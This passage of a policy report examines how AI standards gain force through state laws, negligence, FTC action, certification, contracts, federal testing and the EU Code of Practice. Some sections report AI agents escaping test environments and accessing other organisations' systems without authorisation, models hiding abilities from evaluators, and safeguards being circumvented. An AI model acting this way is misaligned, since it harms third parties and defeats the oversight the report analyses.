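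But developers must also comply with the frameworks they publish. If a developer writes that it will follow the international network's guide to automated evaluations and then skips a step, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The voluntary guide has in effect become legally binding on that developer. This gives its lawyers a reason to write instead that the company is "informed by" the guide, which commits it to very little. The maximum penalty for one violation is also no more than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

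*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. As California implements the law, it still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the published frameworks should be. If the state accepts vague frameworks, the clause on standards will have little effect.

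SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can choose to follow in place of the state's rules on reporting safety incidents, provided it is at least as strict as those rules. A developer that makes this choice and then violates the federal document also violates California law, so federal guidance that is not otherwise binding could become enforceable by the state.

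The Texas law protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided that it "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework. Lawyers often describe the law as a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some liability if it follows a named framework, but the protection is narrower than that. On a literal reading, a company that follows NIST's advice but learns of the violation from the attorney general does not qualify. It is also unclear what substantial compliance would mean, since NIST's guidance has no requirements that a company can pass or fail.

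The words "most recent version" avoid the problem of outdated editions, but they also let a federal agency change the effect of a Texas law. If the White House has NIST delete a subject from its guidance, companies in Texas can neglect that subject and keep their defence. The defence may matter less to the hiring company than to others, because Texas only prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a difference in outcomes is not enough by itself to prove intent. The company's four-point gap between men and women would probably not break this law, although it could still create liability under older employment law.

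Colorado's 2024 law would have gone further by requiring companies that use high-risk AI to run a risk management programme. It named "the latest version" of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as yardsticks for whether the programme was reasonable. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it that May with a narrower law on automated decisions, which starts in January 2027. The new law drops the compulsory programme and mainly requires companies to tell people about such decisions and explain unfavourable ones. The 2024 law had come closest in the United States to making a management-system standard a general measure of legal compliance, but legislators replaced it before it could be tested.

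New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble SB 53. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and repeated violations can cost up to $3 million each. According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

Congress has not overridden these state laws. An earlier executive order, which the law firm Taft summarises in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI rules in court. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that the department had joined the developer xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law, and that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override some state AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so companies have to follow the state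 laws unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

### Reasonable care

Voluntary standards can also affect companies that never adopted them. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and courts often accept industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care involves.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's database and the customer sues the developer. If the developer tested the agent according to ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, it can present its test records as evidence of care. If it ignored the specification, the customer can ask why, though the developer may answer that its own tests were just as good. Neither following the specification nor ignoring it settles the case. But when a law has incorporated a standard, violating it can establish carelessness in many states unless the defendant has a good excuse.

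Following usual industry practice is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather reports that might have kept them in port. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owners responsible because radios were cheap and plainly useful. By the same reasoning, the customer could argue that the agent should have asked for confirmation before deleting anything, even if no standard required it.

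AI standards are weak, which limits their use in court. A jury could conclude from NIST's framework that a developer should have measured a risk. But the framework doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk, so experts for both sides could cite the same page to support opposing conclusions.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, relies on a similar idea of care. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A plaintiff can support such an allegation by pointing to guidance that existed before the event. NIST's January draft on benchmarks drew attention to internet access during tests, but mainly as a cheating risk, so it would be modest evidence that a developer should have expected an attack on another company.

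OpenAI later announced plans for restricted internet access, isolated test environments and closer monitoring, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a court filing in a separate case. But California's rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using precautions taken after an event to prove earlier negligence. Standards that existed before an accident are therefore more useful in court than precautions a company adopts afterward.

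### False claims

A company that advertises its compliance with a standard has to tell the truth about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and in 2016 Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which sold software to dentists, paid $250,000 to settle an FTC case. The FTC alleged that the company had advertised industry-standard encryption while its product used a weaker method than the one NIST recommends. The FTC had to prove only that the advertising was misleading, not that the company was obliged to use NIST's method.

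The same approach would work well against an AI company that falsely claims to have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but less well against one that calls itself "aligned with the NIST AI framework", because so many practices could fit that description. SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their published safety frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

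These rules penalise companies that break their promises but not those that make none, so on their own they could encourage companies to say nothing. SB 53 addresses this by making publication compulsory, but the FTC's general power over deception includes no such requirement.

### The federal testing framework of August 2026

In June 2026 the federal government began to build a testing scheme for the most capable models, in which NIST has only a supporting role. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The process sets a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed it. The agencies also had to design a voluntary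 framework with developers. Under it, a developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order forbids using this part to create a compulsory licence.

On 3 August the White House announced that its AI framework was finished but declined to publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, though the framework itself is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

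Some of the framework's contents have leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. Officials from several agencies take part in the review and have encouraged companies to submit versions close to those they plan to release. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. This is a large gap, because an open model with the same hacking abilities could be harder to control after release than a closed one.

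The government has not disclosed the full text, the terms of participation, the trusted partners or the legal basis. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested these records in August and sued for them on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents.

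There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to hide an ability, and a detailed list of dangerous capabilities might help attackers. These reasons apply to the benchmarks, which Protect Democracy has not requested, but are much weaker for the procedure, the list of participants and the legal basis. Any expert can read NIST's draft on benchmarks and point out a mistake, but only the selected group can do that for this framework.

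A company that declines to take part faces no penalty under the order. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* concludes that the consequences would be commercial and reputational, and that the order gives the government no power to delay a release. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect that such a company could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources or becoming a trusted partner. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that the company could also face criticism if its model later did harm.

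Events in June suggest a stronger pressure. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models down worldwide. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the shutdown came ninety minutes after the directive. The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In its 26 June letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

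At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of the public. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no developer could regard such a request as optional after the government took Anthropic's best models off the market. The centre is a think tank that often criticises the administration, but its argument about incentives is sound, because a developer deciding whether to join has to take that precedent into account.

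The framework did not exist yet when Commerce issued the directive, so the evidence does not show that the department punished Anthropic for refusing to take part. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the directive followed reports that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The law firm also doubts the directive's legal basis. In three advisory opinions since 2009, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it the power it now claimed. An Anthropic customer has challenged the directive in court. Even if the customer wins, a company that lost its main product for 18 days would already have suffered much of the harm.

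The government may later hand part of this work to industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence may permit leading developers to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. US stockbrokers already have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine and expel its members. It works largely because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it. Without a similar law for AI developers, a company could leave the new body whenever its rules became inconvenient.

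### China's mandatory standards

China's government can make a national standard binding from the start. Standards with the prefix "GB" are mandatory, and under the country's Standardisation Law nobody may sell, import or provide products or services that fail them. Standards marked "GB/T" are recommendations.

China's GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content, is mandatory. The government released a draft for comment in September 2024, published the final standard on 28 February 2025 and put it into force on 1 September 2025, together with rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies. The standard therefore went from public draft to legal force in just under a year. EN 18286 took almost exactly as long to go from the opening of its enquiry to citation, but it remains voluntary. The committee responsible for the Chinese standard had already issued a practice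 guide on labelling in August 2023, which gave it a head start.

The standard requires a label that people can notice and another in the file's metadata. On an image, the height of the visible text must be at least 5% of the length of the shortest side. A video must show its label at the beginning for at least two seconds. The metadata must identify the company that generated the content. An inspector can check all this in minutes, but could not do the same for a requirement to "manage risk appropriately". However, precise rules are unusually easy to write for labels, and a correct label on a video shows that a machine made it without giving any assurance that it is harmless.

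A Chinese document can also have force without being a mandatory standard. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document on the security of generative AI services. Regulators used it when companies registered their chatbots, which the law requires before many public launches. It sets pass marks, which Western AI standards mostly lack. For example, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The committee turned the document into a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025.

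Those numbers show that a standards committee can set thresholds for AI when the state wants them. But the thresholds are a poor example for a democratic country, because the first category of content that chatbots must avoid is anything contrary to "core socialist values". A 95% refusal rate can measure refusals to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre as well as refusals to give instructions for a bomb.

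### The WTO rule

World trade law gives countries a reason to use international standards when they write binding rules. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, which are mandatory rules about products. This requirement also covers unpublished standards whose completion is imminent. A country writing rules today on logging in AI products might therefore have to consider ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached its final draft by mid-2026. A regulation that follows international standards and serves a legitimate objective, such as safety, is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

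In 2002 Peru won a case against the EU under this rule. The EU allowed only one species to be sold as "sardines", while an international food standard permitted others under names such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body found that the EU's regulation contradicted the standard and so had not used it as a basis. It also held that the complaining country must prove that the international standard would have been effective and appropriate.

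The rule covers only standards from international standardising bodies. In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the Appellate Body held that such a body must be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members, and that an organisation countries could join only by invitation did not qualify. ISO and IEC should pass this test. The ten-member network of AI institutes and the Frontier Model Forum probably would not, so a country could ignore their guidance without breaking the rule.

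Members may depart from an international standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, such as national security, human safety or preventing deception. The EU could use this exception to defend its decision not to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. EN 18286 is voluntary, so Article 2.4 does not apply to it directly, but a code of practice attached to the agreement places a similar duty on standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC would have a strong argument for departing from ISO/IEC 42001, because it has a different purpose from the Act.

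The agreement also covers goods but not services. A security camera with built-in face recognition is clearly a product, but a chatbot used over the internet is more likely to be a service, for which the WTO's rules on standards are looser. Enforcement is also uncertain because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses can block a ruling by appealing it. The EU and China have joined an alternative appeals arrangement that would apply to a dispute between them, but the United States has not.

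## Certification, contracts and pledges, and whether they change behaviour

A company that ignores a voluntary AI standard can still lose a certificate, a customer or its reputation. Studies of older industries suggest that this pressure can change behaviour when an outsider checks what companies do, and that promises without such checks often achieve little.

### The chain of certification

ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42001 but do not certify anyone against it. A company that wants a certificate hires a firm of auditors, called a certification body, whose competence and impartiality are checked by an accreditation body. BSI is both a certification body and Britain's standards body. The Dutch accreditation body was the first to approve BSI to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and the British one followed in November 2025, according to BSI (2025). The American one approved it in March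 2026, according to BSI (2026).

Accreditation bodies assess certification bodies against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certification of all kinds of management systems. It bars certification bodies from advising clients on the systems they audit and requires someone outside the audit team to decide whether to grant the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) lists as published in July 2025, adds requirements for auditing AI management systems.

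Suppose the 60-employee company that sells applicant-ranking software applies for a certificate. The auditors first read its documents, then interview staff and sample its records to check whether it follows them. If they find a major failure, such as a missing impact assessment, the company must fix it before getting the certificate. Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). If the company later stops testing for bias and does not correct the failure, the certification body can suspend and eventually withdraw the certificate, but it cannot fine the company or take the software off the market.

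Yearly audits can easily miss a lapse because auditors look only at samples. If a company releases 52 versions in a year and skips its bias test on five of them, an auditor who checks five versions at random has a 41% chance of finding a skipped test.

Auditors may also lack independence, because the company they audit chooses and pays them, and a strict auditor risks losing clients to a lenient one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in the first group kept choosing their own auditors. For the second, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had another team recheck some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that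 a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which change mattered most. The auditors were also measuring pollution against a legal limit, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor mostly judges whether a company follows its own procedures. But the conflict of interest is the same, and accreditation only partly addresses it, because accreditation bodies also see just a sample of audits.

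### What a developer's certificate covers

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the audit firm Schellman. Such a certificate shows that auditors have checked how the developer finds and handles AI risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it does not prove a given system is safe, legal or fair. The auditors do not test whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A certificate also has a stated scope, so a buyer should check that it covers the product.

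*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that by September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. A certified company can still have accidents, so these incidents do not prove that the certification audit was careless. At the next surveillance audit, the auditors should ask whether Anthropic found the causes and changed its procedures. If it did, it can keep the certificate.

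It is hard to say how many organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In its survey for 2024, ISO (2025) counted 1,474,118 certificates for quality management, 676,232 for environmental management and 96,709 for information security, but ISO/IEC 42001 was not among the 16 standards covered. Even if it had been, the survey would have missed certificates from unaccredited auditors, since Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* explains that it counts only accredited ones. The figures for established standards also need careful interpretation, as the quality management count rose by 76% in a year, probably more because of better reporting than new certificates.

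Evidence on the effects of ISO/IEC 42001 is also limited, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, as *LAAF* (2026) notes. Many of the first certificates, which last three years, have not yet expired.

### Contracts

A customer can demand more than a standard does. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the hiring company can decide that its four-point gap between men and women is acceptable. Suppose an employer that pays it €300,000 a year will renew only if the gap falls below two points. Retraining the model would cost €150,000, so the company now has a good reason to retrain it, which it did not have from the risk of discrimination cases alone.

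The contract sets the missing limit. The employer can enforce it by withholding payment or ending the contract, but only if the employer notices and cares about a breach. The rejected applicants usually cannot enforce the contract because they are not parties to it.

The payment-card industry has used contracts to spread a security standard to shops around the world. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies released the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard in 2004. A council they founded maintains the standard, but the card networks enforce it through their contracts with banks. These contracts require the banks to make shops comply, and the banks pass this duty on in their own contracts with the shops. When a shop fails to comply, the network charges the bank and the bank charges the shop. After hackers broke into the systems of the US retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa collected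 about $13.3 million from two banks, which recovered it from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa, arguing that the charges were unlawful penalties, and they later settled.

Few shops can do without card payments, so few can ignore the standard. It also contains rules that an assessor can check, such as a ban on storing a card's security code after the payment has gone through. Large shops need a yearly assessment, usually from an approved outside firm, while small ones mostly fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

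Compliance still lapses between assessments. Verizon, which sells such assessments, found that 55% of the organisations it checked partway through the year met every requirement in 2016, but only 28% did in 2019. Passing an assessment did not always keep thieves out. An assessor passed Heartland Payment Systems, a US payment processor, in April 2008, and hackers stole data on as many as 130 million cards from it that year. Visa then removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies. Verizon has reported that the breached companies it investigated were not fully compliant at the time of the breach, but this is weak evidence that the standard works, because investigators who examine a company after a theft will nearly always find some requirement that it missed.

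### Government as a customer

Governments can use their purchases in the same way. In 2026 NIST made an agreement with the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the US government, on evaluating the AI that agencies buy. The agreement does not bind any supplier, but it could have a large effect if agencies start to require a test result in their tenders, because a developer that refused the test would lose the sale.

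The Defense Department has already made NIST guidance binding through its contracts. Since the end of 2017, it has required contractors that handle sensitive information to follow NIST's security guidance, SP 800-171. Most companies assessed themselves. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently using the required safeguards. The department responded with a certification scheme, which it began to write into contracts in November 2025, about eight years after the original requirement took effect. It planned to require outside assessments for many contractors from November 2026.

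Procurement serves the buyer's aims, which may have little to do with safety. A July 2025 executive order required US agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Contracts must require the supplier to pay for removing its model if the agency cancels because the supplier broke these terms. A later administration could attach the same penalty to a failed security test. Procurement also has little influence on a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere.

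### Studies of voluntary schemes

The best-known negative result comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main US trade association later adopted a programme called Responsible Care, whose codes of conduct covered pollution, accidents and other hazards. Members had to commit to the programme, but in its early years it required no outside audit and set no explicit penalties for breaking the codes.

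King and Lenox (2000) compared the programme's members with other chemical companies, using data on about 3,600 US facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's toxic emissions by how harmful the chemicals were, then compared the total with the norm for a facility of that size and industry. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The programme may have given dirtier companies a way to look responsible with little effort, and members who made an effort could not stop others from sharing the credit.

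Later research on the same programme found mixed effects. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) allowed for differences between the companies that joined and those that did not, and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%. But in a companion study of plants between 1988 and 2001, they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. A plausible reason is that a voluntary code can help companies do what already serves their interests. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

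The results for certified management systems are more encouraging. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than those without certification. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for each facility's past emissions and compliance record, and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) estimated that certification to OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace safety, reduced injuries and illnesses at US workplaces by about 20%.

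ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001, like ISO/IEC 42001, let a company set many of its own targets, so the studies are evidence against dismissing process standards as paperwork. But the companies chose to seek certification, and statistical corrections may not remove every difference between them and uncertified companies. An unusually careful manager might both seek a certificate and prevent accidents, even if the certificate has no effect.

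### Scoring AI companies on their promises

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies. Eight more joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and report publicly on what their models can do.

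*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scores 16 companies on the eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company received a point for each indicator on which the researchers found enough evidence in what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 76% of them, and the team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI the highest at 83% and Apple the lowest at 13%.

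Companies scored especially badly on protecting model weights. Eleven of them scored zero, and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits its company scores.) A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may still have defences, and good reasons not to describe them in detail.

High scores can also be misleading. The average score for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that don't make audio or image models met the commitment automatically. Every company got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because all of them belonged to NIST's consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

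Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Forum members are large developers to whom the commitments apply more directly, and they may have had better practices before they joined, so the gap doesn't show that the Forum improved their behaviour. The study has no scores from before 2023, so it cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment and require companies to publish it.

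Newer scorecards also show large gaps. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, had independent experts grade eight developers for its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. The best overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of far more capable systems. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* of the same month, led by researchers at Stanford University, found that the average openness score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. The companies and indicators changed between editions, so part of the fall may come from a harder test.

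### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The pledge calls for four layers of control, according to Mascellino. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole process.

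Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord creates no legal duty, though it mentions possible future laws. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord.

The original text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

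| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Put its own minimum standards for those safeguards into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether it is keeping its promises |

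These steps are easier to check than most of the 2023 promises because they are specific, such as having an auditor on 31 December. But each company writes its own minimum standards, and auditors have no deadline to finish, so a developer could meet every deadline in the table before anyone outside the company had assessed any of its models.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the promise by hiring specialists to attack its models or by paying a firm to review its paperwork. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and reports that state what the assessor left out. Schellman, which certified Anthropic, sells this kind of work and would profit from such rules, but the objection is sound. Gujarat's factories also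 had outside auditors before the experiment, and many of them reported false readings.

### Electricity after the 2003 blackout

North American electricity companies operated under voluntary rules for almost four decades before the rules became law. After a large blackout in 1965, they formed the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which wrote rules for running the shared grid and relied on peer pressure to enforce them. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not cut back. Its alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realise how serious the problem was. The outage spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

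A US-Canadian task force on the August 2003 blackout found that FirstEnergy and others had violated NERC's rules. Its first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties. NERC had wanted this for years, and Congress agreed in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Act allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation and required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve the standards and oversee the body that enforces them. FERC chose NERC's successor as that body in 2006. The first standards became binding in June 2007, less than four years after the blackout. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout in Florida.

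Industry experts still do most of the technical work, drafting the standards and voting on them, while FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to address a particular problem. Of the 107 standards that NERC first submitted, FERC approved 83 and held back 24 until NERC supplied missing information. Some of the 24 were "fill-in-the-blank" standards, which left regional organisations to set the actual criteria. ISO/IEC 42001 similarly leaves each company to set its own criteria, so a regulator with FERC's powers might well refuse to make it binding as it stands.

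The law's effect on reliability is hard to measure because every large utility came under it at once and companies were also investing in better equipment. A later failure in Texas suggests what can happen when advice stays voluntary. After cold weather caused outages there in 2011, FERC and NERC recommended that power plants prepare for winter, but did not require it. In February 2021 many plants froze or ran short of gas, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather standards that August.

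### What made the difference

| Scheme | Outside check | Cost of failing | Evidence on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, early years | None required | Little | More pollution than comparable plants, but fewer accidents |
| ISO 14001 | Yearly audit by a firm the company pays | Loss of the certificate | Emissions fell more than at uncertified facilities |
| Card security standard | Yearly assessment of large shops | Charges; possible loss of card payments | Many lapses between assessments |
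| 2023 White House commitments | None | Bad publicity | Public evidence for 53% of indicators on average |
| Electricity standards since 2007 | NERC, under a federal regulator | Fines | No clean comparison |

ISO 14001 appears to work without fines, so fines alone do not explain the pattern. ISO 14001 differs most clearly from Responsible Care in requiring a yearly audit. But the facilities that Potoski and Prakash studied also had to obey the Clean Air Act, so a manager who improved the company's procedures lowered the risk of a penalty. Fewer laws of that kind apply to AI developers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may therefore have more effect on a seller of medical devices, which a regulator already oversees, than on a developer whose main duty is to follow its own policy.

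Compliance also depends on whether a company can opt out. A shop that leaves the card scheme loses most of its customers, and a utility can't opt out of federal law. A signatory to the September accord, however, can leave without a set penalty, and its competitors may never have joined. Large customers could make leaving harder if enough of them demanded the same audit, but a developer with the best model has a strong bargaining position.

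The older evidence applies least well to AI where it depends on measurement. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care because US law made factories report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not they belonged to the programme. No comparable record exists of how often AI models deceive users or escape their test environments. The accord has only six signatories and no good comparison group, so even if all six reported honestly, it would be hard to separate the accord's effect from other changes in the industry. One advantage of having so few signatories is that a few well-qualified auditors could examine each company closely.

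Yearly audits also suit a chemical plant better than a developer that releases a new model every two months. Desai describes a new scheme that retests AI agents every quarter to keep up, and combines these tests with an established kind of audit of a company's security controls.

The electricity case is the most complete model for AI, but Congress made the standards binding only after 50 million people had lost power. Utilities restored most of it within a few days, and investigators could then work out which rules the companies had broken. If a society waited for a comparable AI disaster before making its standards binding, it might not get the same chance to recover and learn.

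## What has been agreed about catastrophic risks from the most capable models

The most detailed multi-stakeholder agreement on catastrophic AI risks is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers who sign this voluntary code promise to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make weapons, and to report serious incidents. But each developer sets its own limit on acceptable risk. Published US government guidance on the same risks has no common limit either, and NIST appears to have abandoned the most relevant document at the draft stage.

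### How the EU wrote its code

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their "systemic risks" (roughly, large-scale harms from highly capable models), report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It leaves the details of these duties to codes of practice, which the Commission's AI Office must arrange.

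The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, many of them academics, to lead four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group on technical measures against systemic risks. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere joined the first meeting in September 2024. The chairs published three drafts, collected comments on each, and released the final text on 10 July 2025. They missed the legal deadline by about ten weeks but finished in nine months, compared with 41 for EN 18286.

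The drafting was fast partly because nobody outside had a vote. The chairs decided which comments to accept, much as NIST's staff do. They also held separate workshops for model providers. Corporate Europe Observatory, which later complained to the Ombudsman about JTC 21, argued that this gave the companies too much influence. The chairs needed to hear from the companies that would have to run the tests, but those companies had the most to gain from a weaker text. In the third draft, the chairs moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess to a list of risks to consider.

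### What the safety chapter requires

The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. It has ten commitments and requires signatories to always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people.

A signatory first writes a safety framework that divides each risk into tiers. It must define the tiers mainly by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that its model has not reached. It then decides which tiers are acceptable and leaves a safety margin in case its tests have missed something. If the risk of a new model is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead, which can mean delaying the release or withdrawing a model already on the market.

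Two developers could apply these rules to the same model and reach opposite results. Suppose that in a trial, 30% of untrained people complete a risky laboratory task with the model's help, compared with 20% without it, so the model makes success 1.5 times as likely. One developer might set the threshold for its unacceptable tier at 1.4 times the unaided success rate, and the other at 3 times. The first would have to add safeguards, while the second could release the model as it is. Both would have measurable tiers and could write a plausible justification for them.

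The code is more specific about how to test. Evaluations must be at least state of the art, and testers must have enough time (the code gives 20 business days as an example). A signatory must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

The signatory explains its results and decision in a model report, which it sends to the AI Office by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. It publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

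Serious incidents have fixed reporting deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report to the authorities within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

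The drafters agreed on how many days a developer has to report a death, but not on how capable a model must be before it is too dangerous to release.

### Signatures and enforcement

About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

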